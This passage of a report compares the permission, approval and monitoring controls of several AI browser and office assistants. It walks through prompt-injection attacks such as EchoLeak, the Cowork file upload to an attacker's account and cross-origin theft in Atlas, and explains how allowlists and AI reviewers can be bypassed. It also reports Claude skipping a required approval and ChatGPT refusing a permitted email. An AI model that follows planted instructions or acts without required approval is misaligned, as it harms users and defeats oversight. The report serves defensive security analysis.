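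The cautious wording is fitting because these checks are less predictable than matching an address against a list. The software has to recognize that a button sends a payment, and website designers can make such a button look like anything. Parker groups these checks with Google's other safety classifiers and says the company is still improving their accuracy. Another classifier examines each page for prompt injection while the planner works and blocks actions based on content it flags as hostile, though Parker acknowledges that it cannot catch everything.

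Administrators have fewer controls. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, they can switch auto browse on or off and list the web addresses where it may or may not act. Changes to Chrome settings usually take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, which is slow for stopping an attack in progress. Google has announced auto browse for eligible Workspace users in the United States, but the May 2026 version of its administrator page listed the feature as unavailable to managed users.

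Customers who pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can apply data-loss rules to the agent as well as to employees. These rules detect sensitive data and block its transfer. Berschadski adds that an agent cannot open or export data unless its user is authorized to do so. Chrome's history marks the pages the agent visited.

Individual users can turn off auto browse in Chrome's settings or stop a task while it runs. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and holds users responsible for mistakes and unexpected purchases. This advice is in some tension with the design, because Google built the critic and site limits to stop attacks that users would not notice.

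### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension relies more on the user's choice of approval mode. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, there are three:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. An older version of the side panel instead shows a plan with a list of websites, and the user approves the plan as a whole.
- In "Automatically approve", Claude keeps working while a safety check reviews each action and blocks those it judges unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it goes back to asking before every step.
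- In "Skip all approvals", Claude does not stop to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

The current side panel, which runs as a Cowork session, defaults to automatic mode, so users who don't change the mode rely on an AI reviewer. Anthropic says outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past this reviewer before release, but it advises users to watch closely or switch to manual approval for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The guide does not specify whether the reviewer is shielded from page content, as Chrome's critic is.

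In manual mode, the user can allow a single action, allow all actions on a website, or refuse. Permission for a whole site still leaves some separate approvals in place, including for downloads and for entering potentially sensitive information. Anthropic also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode:

- changing permission settings
- granting authorizations
- entering potentially sensitive information into websites
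- permanently deleting files, emails or messages.

"Skip all approvals" therefore does not skip every approval, despite its name.

Another list covers actions that Claude may not take at all, including making purchases, creating accounts, trading investments, changing system files and "completing instructions from emails or web content". The last item differs from the others because it amounts to a ban on being misled by prompt injection. No simple rule in code could enforce it, since a program would have to distinguish instructions from information. It also covers harmless requests, such as following the steps on a help page. It is better understood as a statement of what Anthropic trains and screens for than as a limit comparable to a blocked website.

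On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can restrict Claude to approved sites or block particular sites, regardless of what the user has allowed. The defaults changed during 2026. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a security vendor, reports that the default blocks had narrowed to adult content and known pirated material. Banks and investment platforms, previously blocked, now only trigger a request for permission. Harmonic also reports that Anthropic turned the extension on by default for Enterprise customers on 10 September 2026, unless they had already disabled it. An administrator who last reviewed the settings in the summer could therefore have a different policy by the autumn.

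### ChatGPT's browsers and approval modes

OpenAI now offers three ways for ChatGPT to browse, which differ mainly in whose signed-in sessions the assistant uses. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the desktop app's browser keeps its own cookies and sign-ins, separate from the user's Chrome profile. The Chrome extension works in the user's existing profile, with its open tabs and signed-in accounts. The third browser runs on a remote computer and also has its own sessions. A user who wants to keep the assistant away from a bank account open in Chrome can therefore choose a browser that has no session with the bank.

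OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, from June 2026, describes an assistant that asks before it uses each new website. The user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or refuse, and can also keep lists of allowed and blocked domains. The assistant needs new approval each time it reads the browser's history, because history can expose searches and internal addresses. Another setting turns off the questions about websites, and OpenAI labels it "Elevated Risk".

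During installation, the extension may request permission to read and change all data on all websites, which is much broader than the site-by-site approval the user gives the assistant. With that permission, Chrome does not confine the extension to the approved sites, and OpenAI's software enforces the narrower limits. Approval by website is also too coarse to separate the user's own account from text written by strangers on mail and social media sites, which contain both.

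OpenAI says that ChatGPT, when using its remote browser, will ask before it confirms a booking, makes a payment or takes another step that is hard to reverse, even on an approved site. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a sign-in form that sends the user's name and password directly to the remote browser, where the model cannot see them. Before the form appears, a review model checks the request for signs of phishing. The sign-in persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

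For files and commands on the user's own computer, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, distinguishes the sandbox from approvals. The sandbox limits which files and networks ChatGPT can reach, and approvals determine what happens when a task requires access beyond those limits. In the standard mode, ChatGPT can read and edit files in its workspace but asks the user before going outside it or using the internet. Auto-review mode has the same limits, but an AI reviewer decides on these requests instead of the user. Full access removes both the sandbox limits and the approval requests. An organization can disable modes for its employees.

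The resulting choices closely resemble Anthropic's:

| Who decides | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT on local files | ChatGPT's remote browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Manually approve | Ask for approval | Always ask |
| An AI reviewer | Automatically approve | Auto-review | Auto approve |
| Nobody | Skip all approvals | Full access | Always allow |

Despite the similar names, the reviewers examine different things. Anthropic's reviewer checks every action, while OpenAI's local reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it would not check an unwise edit inside the workspace. In the remote browser, the automatic setting checks the web address and consults the user if the address seems unsafe. That check could catch an imitation of a bank's website, but it would do little to detect a hostile message on a legitimate one.

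### Microsoft 365 Copilot and inherited access

Microsoft's main control in the office suite is the file permissions that Copilot inherits from the employee. Code enforces these permissions, so planted text cannot give the employee access to another file. File owners and administrators set the permissions, often years before anyone planned to use an assistant.

Old sharing decisions matter more once a company adopts Copilot. Suppose somebody shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company in 2019 by choosing the wrong link. The mistake may have done little harm for years because few employees knew where the file was. Copilot can search everything an employee may open, so an ordinary question about pay might bring up the spreadsheet. A hostile email that misled the assistant could also make it run the same search for an outsider. The permission check would work correctly in both cases,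 since the employee had access to the file.

Administrators can add limits that depend on the file as well as the reader. A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that an employee or an automatic rule applies to a document or email. According to Microsoft's documentation for Purview, its data-governance suite, a label can encrypt the item. Copilot can then process the content only if the employee has the right to extract it as well as view it. Data-loss prevention rules can also stop Copilot from processing items with chosen labels, even for employees who can open them.

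These rules work well for a company that labels its documents consistently. They don't protect the forgotten spreadsheet if nobody labeled it, and a badly shared document is quite likely to be badly labeled too. Microsoft also runs filters that look for injected instructions in what Copilot reads. The filters apply even if the customer hasn't corrected its labels and sharing settings, but they are classifiers, so they work only if they recognize the attack.

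### Connectors and limits on single actions

Clinton's guide describes two steps for connecting Claude Cowork to services outside a suite. An administrator must first enable a connector for the organization, and each employee must then authorize their own account before the agent can reach it. On Enterprise plans, administrators can limit a connector to certain roles. Clinton points out that choosing the connectors also means choosing which data the agent can reach.

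Administrators can also remove individual actions from a connector, for example by letting Claude search files but not delete them, or draft emails but not send them. Clinton recommends the draft-only setting when an assistant handles email and uses web search results, because strangers write those results. With that setting, a person reviews each message before sending it.

Removing an action is a strong control because it works even if nobody recognizes an attack. If a connector has no tool for sending mail, a misled model cannot send mail through it. But the limit applies only to that connector. Clinton warns that Claude in Chrome and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, have more freedom, and that an agent could delete a production resource through an engineer's browser. By the same reasoning, an assistant that cannot send mail through its connector might open webmail in Chrome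 and send it from there. An administrator who removes an action from a connector therefore also has to block the corresponding website.

Approvals further restrict the remaining actions. Harmonic Security reports that, by default, users on Team and Enterprise plans cannot permanently approve connector tools that can change data and must approve them again for each task. ChatGPT can get only what the original service, the workspace and the user all allow through a connected app. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user's app settings cannot override workspace policies or change what the account can access in the service.

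### Folders, sandboxes and outbound limits in Claude Cowork

In Claude Cowork, the desktop app enforces the user's choice of folders by checking every request for a local file against the user's permissions. If the app is closed, a cloud session cannot reach the computer.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes cloud sessions as the default, with local sessions available for existing desktop deployments. In a cloud session, the agent and any code it writes run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets its own sandbox, which cannot reach private network addresses, and Anthropic destroys it when the session ends.

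A local session has a narrower sandbox. Code that Claude writes runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, but the agent's main loop, file tools and web requests run outside it, in the desktop app. Anthropic says approval prompts, administrators' policies and network limits govern those parts. A customer who hears that Cowork "runs in a sandbox" could easily assume that the virtual machine contains everything.

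Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects them from theft. A cloud sandbox holds only temporary tokens that expire within hours, while connector tokens stay on Anthropic's servers. When Claude uses a connector, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential to the request, so an attacker who takes over the sandbox finds no mailbox token to steal. Separating the credentials does not solve the confused deputy problem, however. The proxy also adds the credential to requests from a misled agent, so the attacker may still be able to use the mailbox for the rest of the session.

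Anthropic uses an outbound allowlist, which lists the only network destinations an assistant's environment may send data to. All traffic from the cloud sandbox passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure. Administrators set the network policy, and Enterprise organizations start with no network access. Clinton calls the allowlist the strongest control against prompt injection, reasoning that an attacker who has misled the agent still has to get the data out.

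The reasoning is sound for traffic the list covers, but the exceptions are large. Anthropic states that the network limits do not apply to web search, web fetch (a tool that retrieves pages), or connections through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking assistants to other services. Claude in Chrome is also exempt. Web fetch can retrieve only search results and addresses the user has shared, and administrators can disable web search and the Chrome extension. Unless they disable the extension, an Enterprise customer with "no network access" may still have an assistant that types into websites through an employee's browser.

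An allowlist's protection also depends on what outsiders can do at the approved destinations. If a permitted service accepts uploads to anyone's account, an attacker can receive data there, as researchers demonstrated against Cowork in January 2026.

When something goes wrong, administrators can use one setting to disable connectors for every user at once, including in sessions that are already running. They can also withdraw access from one group, or stop a single connector from writing data while still letting it read. Clinton advises companies to plan all three responses before an incident. Disabling connectors does not by itself cut off access to folders or the browser, which have their own settings.

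### Audit records for Claude Cowork

Clinton's July 2026 guide warned that the Compliance API, through which customers retrieve records of Claude's use, did not cover Cowork. Anthropic later extended it to Cowork, first in beta, according to its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Harmonic Security dates general availability to 26 August. The API now also covers Claude in Chrome.

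According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, Enterprise customers can obtain the user's prompts, Claude's replies, its tool calls and the text the tools returned. Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years unless the customer sets another period. An organization has to enable the service first, and sessions that ended before then do not appear. Only the account's Primary Owner can enable it, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, so a security administrator may have to ask someone else to do it.

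The transcripts would help investigators reconstruct many attacks, but not all. They omit the model's hidden reasoning and replace images and PDFs with a placeholder. If an attacker planted instructions in a photographed receipt, the investigator would see that Claude had opened an image, but not the image itself. The interface also shortens long tool results to 10,000 bytes unless the investigator requests more, so text near the end of a long web page may be missing at first. For local sessions, the transcript shows only what Claude received and returned, not everything that happened on the computer.

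Team and Enterprise administrators can also stream Cowork's activity to their own security systems for live monitoring, using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, no data flows until an administrator sets a destination. The stream includes the size of a tool's result and whether the tool succeeded, but not the result's content, so it is more useful for detecting a problem than for explaining it.

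Neither record stops an action, but Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes another feature, inference hooks, that can. The customer's own security server receives each covered prompt before the model does and can block it. A company that uses this feature does some of the filtering that the vendor would otherwise do alone.

Anthropic warns that the security tools that companies use on employees' computers cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's local virtual machine or its cloud sandbox, so these records matter more.

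### Filing travel receipts

A single task can involve many of these controls. Suppose an employee asks Claude Cowork to read photos of receipts in a folder, enter the details into the company's expense website and submit the claim. The website has no connector, so Claude uses the employee's own Chrome browser.

1. The administrator has to allow Cowork and Claude in Chrome. If the company restricts Claude to approved websites, the administrator also has to approve the expense site.
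2. The employee connects the folder of receipts. The desktop app then gives Claude access to that folder through its file tools and refuses requests for folders the employee has not connected.
3. The employee chooses an approval mode or leaves the automatic default in place.
4. Claude opens the photos, which go to Anthropic's servers for processing. Detectors scan them for planted instructions, and the employee does not have to approve anything.
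5. Claude opens the expense site, where the employee is already signed in. In manual mode, the employee can allow the whole site or only one action. In automatic mode, the AI reviewer decides.
6. Claude fills in the form. Anthropic requires the employee's permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information, but its guide does not define the term. A hotel bill with a home address might qualify, and a taxi fare might not.
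7. Claude submits the claim. In manual mode, this needs another approval unless the employee has allowed the whole site. In automatic mode, it needs only the reviewer's.
8. If the site rejects a hotel charge, Claude may want the expense policy from the shared drive. The administrator must have enabled a connector to the drive, and the employee must have authorized it. Permission to read is enough.
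9. If Claude then offers to delete the photos, it has to ask, whatever the mode.

In automatic mode, the employee might therefore see one request, or none, between typing the task and learning that Claude has filed the claim. Google's design would add two checks, because Gemini in Chrome asks the user to approve a plan before it starts and aims to ask again before it submits a web form. OpenAI's extension can upload a local file only after the user has allowed access to file addresses in Chrome's extension settings, but this is a general permission that the user does not grant again for each receipt.

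Suppose text hidden in a hotel's bill leads Claude to change the bank account for the reimbursement. Claude has permission to read the folder and use the site, and editing the form is part of the task. The outbound allowlist does not apply, because the data leaves through Chrome. Code can limit where Claude works, but in this design it does not check whether the form is right. The remaining defenses are Claude's training, the injection detectors, the AI reviewer and an employee who might notice the wrong account number.

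### Controls by party

Harmonic Security warns that employees can bypass an organization's settings by switching to a personal Claude account on a work computer. Enterprise customers can block this on their own networks by using a proxy that marks traffic with the organization's identity, but Team customers cannot.

OpenAI says each website ultimately decides whether to admit its remote browser, and it gives site owners instructions for doing so. Sites have more difficulty making that choice when an assistant works inside the user's own browser and does not identify itself, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

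The table below groups the main controls by the party that sets them. Vendors' documents show only how the products are meant to behave, and outside inspectors have found products that behave differently.

| Party | Control | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training against planted instructions | The assistant's model |
| Provider | Injection detectors and filters | A second model |
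| Provider | Chrome's critic and Claude's automatic action check | A second model |
| Provider | Limits on the sites Gemini can read or use | Browser code, with a second model choosing the sites |
| Provider | Sandboxes and separate storage of credentials | Code |
| Administrator | Access to the product, approved and blocked sites | Code |
| Administrator | Available connectors and the actions within them | Code |
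| Administrator | Outbound allowlist for the sandbox | Code |
| Administrator | Labels and data-loss rules | Code, if the labels or detection are right |
| Administrator | Off switch and audit records | Code, with a person deciding when to act |
| User | Connected folders and authorized accounts | Code |
| User | Approval mode | Code routes the decision to a person, an AI reviewer or nobody |
| User | Approval of plans and single actions | A person, when the product asks |
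| Website | Admission of automated visitors | The site's code, if it can recognize them |

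## What outside inspections found

Anyone with an account can check a vendor's description of a product by changing the settings, giving the assistant tasks and recording what it does. Researchers at the University of Washington published two such inspections in 2026, one covering five assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI and the other covering seven browsers. The researchers could not see the products' source code, so they could establish what a product did but often had to guess why.

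### How 21 proposals handle permissions

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) began with systems that researchers had proposed and used them as a standard for judging commercial products. They focus on user-level permissions, which are rules that a person sets for their own assistant. A product-level rule, which the maker applies to everyone, might let the assistant send passport details only to recognized airlines. That rule would be too strict for a traveler who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

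Between April and early June 2026, the researchers collected 30 papers and systems by following citations. They discarded nine that dealt only with standalone language models, set only product-level rules or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed papers, 12 preprints and one open-source program.

Michael and Roesner sorted each proposal by how the user states a policy, how the system derives an internal rule from it, and how the system enforces that rule. For example, if a user types that the assistant must never email anyone outside the company, a model might translate the sentence into a rule about email addresses, and ordinary code might then check every outgoing message. The counts below come from their labels, and some proposals use more than one approach.

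| Stage | Approach | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the policy | The user states nothing | 5 |
| | Plain language | 6 |
| | Security labels, such as public or private | 3 |
| | A choice from fixed options | 5 |
| | Structured rules | 2 |
| | Any program the user cares to write | 1 |
| Deriving the internal rule | No derivation | 1 |
| | A model predicts the rule from the request or context | 7 |
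| | A model translates the user's policy | 4 |
| | Code translates the user's policy | 2 |
| | The system uses the policy exactly as stated | 9 |
| Enforcing it | Nothing beyond the agent's own compliance | 1 |
| | Checks supplied by outside tools | 1 |
| | An AI reviewer | 3 |
| | Code that a model writes | 4 |
| | Ordinary code | 12 |
| | The user, during the task | 3 |

Ten of the proposals store the policy internally as structured rules, but only two ask users to write them. In the other eight, a model produces the rules. This saves users a lot of work but moves the risk to an earlier stage, because the model may get a rule wrong and code may then enforce it perfectly. A user who never sees the rule has no way to notice the mistake.

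Three aims recur in the proposals: little effort for the user, policies in a formally defined language, and deterministic enforcement. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieves all three, but their own lists place one system, FORGE, under all three, so their conclusion may be too strong. None of the 21 proposals comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Only one treats the assistant's provider as a possible adversary, although cloud assistants send the user's data to the provider.

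### Walkthroughs of five assistants

The commercial products did better than the proposals at letting users change permissions but worse on the three aims. Michael and Roesner examined chat assistants with access to Gmail (Claude and ChatGPT), desktop assistants with access to a folder (Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex), and ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser.

In late May and early June 2026, outside inspectors set up each product in a clean environment with a new account. They granted a few permissions, asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under every available setting. Then they withdrew permission and tried again. For Claude's chat assistant, they could also read a log of its Gmail requests in the browser's console.

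Four of the five products asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial systems used approval during a task as of April 2026. Michael and Roesner worry that users who see too many requests will grant too much, but their more surprising results came when a product did not ask.

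### An approval that Claude skipped

In Claude's chat assistant, the researchers set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. The log showed that Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

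Michael and Roesner conclude that under this setting an AI reviewer sometimes decides in the user's place, without notice. The user can turn the reviewer off only by cutting off the tool. The log is strong evidence that Claude skipped the approval, but weaker evidence about what made the decision, because a model's explanation of its own behavior is unreliable and a rule in ordinary code that exempts drafts could produce the same entry. However, Claude skipped the approval only some of the time, which suggests that a model made the decision.

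The draft did no harm, since the researchers had asked for it and a draft stays in the account. But people choose "Needs approval" because they want to see every action, including those the assistant considers justified. An assistant misled by planted text may also consider its actions justified. The researchers tested this with harmless tasks, so the test does not show whether an attacker could get past the setting the same way. They mention no reply or fix from Anthropic.

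ChatGPT's chat mode also appeared to use an AI check, but to refuse actions rather than approve them. When the researchers asked it to send an email they had written to resemble a prompt injection, it refused. Michael and Roesner also count this as a loss of user control, but acknowledge that it is less risky. The risk is much lower because a mistaken refusal only wastes some of the user's time, whereas a mistaken approval may let an attacker act.

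Codex was the most open about its AI reviewer, which was off by default and had its own setting. That setting applied to every tool in a session, so users could not let the reviewer decide about routine tools while making the decisions about riskier tools themselves.

### Folder access in Claude Cowork

The researchers could grant Claude Cowork access to a folder but could not revoke it in the app. New sessions started without the earlier permissions, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had its access when they reopened it. A warning in the app had suggested that starting a new task would end that access. The only ways they found to remove the access permanently were to use a control in the computer's operating system, if it had one, or to uninstall the app.

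This matters most when a user has connected the wrong folder or learns that a session has read a hostile file, because starting a new session leaves the old one unchanged. The old session cannot use the folder until someone reopens that session, but a user returning to unfinished work has good reason to reopen it.

Part of this has changed. In the cloud sessions that are now the default, closing the desktop app interrupts access to local files but doesn't revoke the permission. According to its documentation, the app checks each file request, but this solves the problem only if the user can edit an old session's permissions.

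The documentation and the walkthrough also differ on enforcement. Michael and Roesner list Cowork both among products that ask the user and among those with no known enforcement beyond the agent's compliance. They may have missed a check in code, since an outsider who sees a refusal cannot easily tell whether it came from code or the model. Anthropic may also have changed the product since they tested it.

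### Agent mode without permission requests

ChatGPT's agent mode had the opposite problem from its chat mode. The researchers found no permission settings for the remote browser and no way to approve or refuse the assistant's actions there. The assistant opened Gmail without asking for permission, which it needed outside agent mode.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents already in use, described ChatGPT Agent as requiring user approval for sensitive operations. Both accounts could be accurate. If the product asks before a purchase but treats opening a mailbox as routine, a short series of email tasks might never trigger a request for approval. The walkthrough found no setting that shows users which actions count as sensitive.

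OpenAI's published design now differs more from this finding than from the other two main findings. The remote browser's approval settings now include one that always asks for approval, although a new walkthrough would be needed to confirm that it does.

### The permission chosen and the permission in effect

Five products from two companies are a small sample, but Zhang and Wang found similar problems in a survey of 18 web agents. Their paper, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, appeared in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. As Michael and Roesner summarize it, the survey found overly coarse permissions, missing or deceptive options for revoking them, and a gap between the "interaction-level" authorization the user selects and the broader "system-level" authorization that takes effect.

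OpenAI's Chrome extension can have this kind of gap because the user approves sites one at a time, while Chrome may have given the extension permission for all websites. In Cowork, the gap came from old sessions, which kept their access longer than the warning led the user to expect.

This gap is a problem for any division of responsibility that relies on the user's choices, because a user who approved one website has not knowingly accepted the risk of access to every website. The vendor is much better placed than the user to close the gap, since it knows both permissions and can state them together.

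### AI reviewers in closed products

Michael and Roesner complained more broadly that users often had to choose between constant requests and an AI reviewer they could neither see into nor control. Anthropic has since relied more on reviewers. One decides on actions in Claude Code's "auto mode", which version 2.1.283 made the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can turn auto mode off, which is an improvement on the hidden decision in Claude's chat assistant.

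*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compared what three of these reviewers read. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code, another coding agent, read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the results that tools return. Codex's reviewer also reads shortened tool results and can run its own read-only queries. As with Chrome's critic, withholding tool results shields a reviewer from much planted text but gives it less context. Codex's reviewer can make a better-informed decision, but an attacker can reach it through the text it reads.

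*Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, could test Claude Code's reviewer only inside the product, because Anthropic does not release it separately. So the researchers had to get the agent to propose each action they wanted the reviewer to judge. When the user's message contained the instruction to propose an action, the reviewer allowed every action. The researchers got verdicts on the actions themselves only by moving the instruction to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. The agent never proposed some of the actions, so they scored this reviewer on fewer cases than the other defenses.

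The reviewer's response to the user's message and Claude's explanation for the unapproved draft both seem to count a request as permission. Treating a request this way makes sense when the user names the exact action, but it is less safe when the user describes a goal and the assistant chooses the steps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some oversteps when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

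### Seven browsers and a page about Alice

In the browser study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined what an assistant could read and do on websites, whatever permissions the user had chosen. They tested the latest stable versions of seven browsers on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its Agent Mode.

The researchers built web pages about a fictional person called Alice, and each part of a page named a different animal that she liked. They then asked each assistant which animals Alice likes, and its answer showed which parts it had read. An assistant that mentioned horses, for example, had read a frame embedded in the page.

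The tests covered three areas:

- **Reading:** whether the assistant read embedded frames, other tabs, hidden elements and text outside the visible area, and whether it saw pages as the signed-in user did.
- **Input and actions:** whether it read what the user had typed, entered text when the user or the page asked, and ran its own JavaScript, the programming language of web pages.
- **Memory:** whether it carried information from one site to another through its chats.

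The researchers recorded a "yes" after one successful attempt, and a "no" only after trying at least three times in new chats. This is a sensible rule for finding weaknesses, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, but it does not measure how often an assistant behaves in a certain way.

| Browser and assistant | Read a frame from another origin | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page asked | Used past chats in other tabs |
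|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | With permission | With permission | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |

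All the assistants could see pages as the signed-in user saw them, although Atlas's Agent Mode could do so only after the user switched it to a logged-in state. Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots. Copilot in Edge could not read frames but could freely read other tabs, even those from different origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner take this inconsistency as a sign that browser makers have not settled how assistants should fit into existing security rules.

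### Cross-site data theft in Atlas

The researchers completed a data theft only in Atlas's Agent Mode. On their own test pages, planted text led the assistant to read content from an embedded frame from another origin and submit it to the owner of the surrounding page. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame obtaining content from the page around it.

The reverse attack is more worrying in practice because many ordinary pages contain advertisements in frames, and one hostile advertisement could target whatever the surrounding page displays. A hostile page may have little to steal from a frame, since websites with private data often refuse to appear inside another site's frame, or browsers withhold the user's cookies there.

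OpenAI declined the report because the researchers did not have a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Their planted text was a simplified example, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how easily a real attacker could mislead the model. But it shows what the browser permits after the model has been misled, and OpenAI's reason for declining the report doesn't address that. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully to their reports, while Anthropic had not replied by April.

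Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack because they could read across origins and type into pages, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner had no working prompt injection for them. In a simple test, all three refused to follow a page's instructions even though the user had told them to. The researchers did not look for more sophisticated injections, so the refusals show only that the assistants resisted an easy attempt.

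Later research showed that Comet could be made to leak data between origins. Wang and colleagues planted text on imitation websites that users visited after a page with private information. Comet leaked the information with each of the three models they tried. With a Gemini model, it did so in all 30 runs that ended at an imitation Google form. The data came from the assistant's memory of the earlier page rather than from a frame. This result doesn't carry over to Gemini in Chrome, which has different safeguards around the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had found no published safety evaluations of Comet as an agent and no outside testing.

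### Why the same-origin policy comes to depend on the model

Browser code enforces the same-origin policy on a page's scripts, and text on the page cannot turn it off. But an assistant that reads both a page and a frame from another origin has data that the policy keeps from the page's scripts. If the assistant can also type into the page, that data stays private only as long as the assistant doesn't follow planted instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore conclude that the same-origin policy becomes only as strong as the assistant's resistance to prompt injection.

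Their conclusion applies only to browsers whose assistants can both read across origins and act. Firefox AI Mode could do neither. When the user clicked a button to summarize a page, Firefox sent the assistant the text of the outer page but not of its frames. The researchers could read the prompt Firefox sent, so they knew the limit was part of the browser's design. A misled assistant in Firefox might still give the user a false summary, but it could not submit data to a website. Because it could not act, it also could not fill in a form or complete a purchase for the user.

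Some of the other negative results are less reassuring. In early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in its summaries, but in the final tests it did not. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to leave the text out and may still have been able to read it. If so, a cleverly worded page might get the model to include the text again, whereas it could not make Firefox send text that the browser's code leaves out.

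The result for Gemini in Chrome is puzzling because Google had announced in December 2025 that Chrome would limit its agent to origins relevant to the task. Chrome may have classified the test frame as relevant because the user had asked about the page that contained it, or the limit may not have applied to simple questions about a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google had not made clear how Chrome determines relevance or how well that decision withstands hostile input.

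The researchers were most concerned about Claude in Chrome because it could run its own JavaScript on any page or frame. In one demonstration, instructions in a frame led Claude to alter the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed. The researchers had turned on a setting that let Claude carry out its plans without asking each time, so users who kept the approvals had somewhat more protection than the tests reflect.

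The researchers also described a risk that does not require prompt injection. Comet correctly listed seven animals that had appeared in pages and chats earlier in the tests, which shows that its memory can mix information from different websites. They did not test a fake bank's website, but if the user had visited one, Comet might later give them the false phone number from that site.

In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Their public guidance from April is milder, advising caution in general and particular caution with Claude in Chrome.

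The products have changed considerably since testing began. Google added auto browse to Chrome during the research, so Gemini could type into pages only in the final tests. OpenAI retired Atlas in August. Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available the same month, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), and its current side panel uses an AI reviewer by default. Roesner and Kohlbrenner have published their test pages, so others can repeat the tests on the current versions.

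## Disclosed attacks and recorded accidents

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed their data theft on pages they had built. Other researchers have attacked assistants on real services such as Gmail, WhatsApp and Amazon, and published what they were able to access. Most of these attacks are proofs of concept, run on test accounts to show that an attack can work, and the researchers usually tell the vendor before they publish. They call many of the attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't click on anything the attacker sent, though the victim usually still asks the assistant to do something, such as summarize the inbox.

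### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an early attack on Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. The attacker's instructions arrived in an email that the employee didn't have to open, because Copilot could retrieve it later while answering a question. Since Copilot had the employee's access to mail and files, the attack could send internal data outside the company without the employee clicking anything. Aim had already reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

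Microsoft's filters for injected instructions did not stop the email, and its limits on Copilot's output did not stop the data from leaving. The employer's file permissions worked as intended, since the employee was entitled to open everything Copilot read. Placing responsibility with Microsoft fits CoSAI's table, which makes the developer of a finished product accountable for the documents the product retrieves. The employer could have reduced the possible loss by narrowing the employee's access, but only Microsoft could fix the product.

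### Claude Cowork and a trusted destination

PromptArmor, another security company, published an attack on Claude Cowork in January 2026, the same week Anthropic released the product as a research preview. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, the attacker hid instructions in a file that the user asked Cowork to analyze. The user had connected a folder of confidential files. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded one of those files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

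Claude's code ran in a virtual machine that blocked almost every outside destination but allowed Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use the company's models. The outbound allowlist let the file through because the API was an approved destination, but it did not check whose account would receive the file.

Clinton's case for the allowlist has an important exception. Administrators can remove a file-sharing site from the list, but they can't easily remove the company that runs the assistant. Anthropic is better placed to close this gap. For example, it could use ordinary code to reject uploads from the sandbox that don't use the customer's own credentials.

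PromptArmor said the same flaw had appeared in Claude Code in October 2025, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, but PromptArmor pointed out that the company was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organize their desktops, where many people keep such files. The user in the demonstration chose the wrong folder, but the choice was close to a use Anthropic had recommended.

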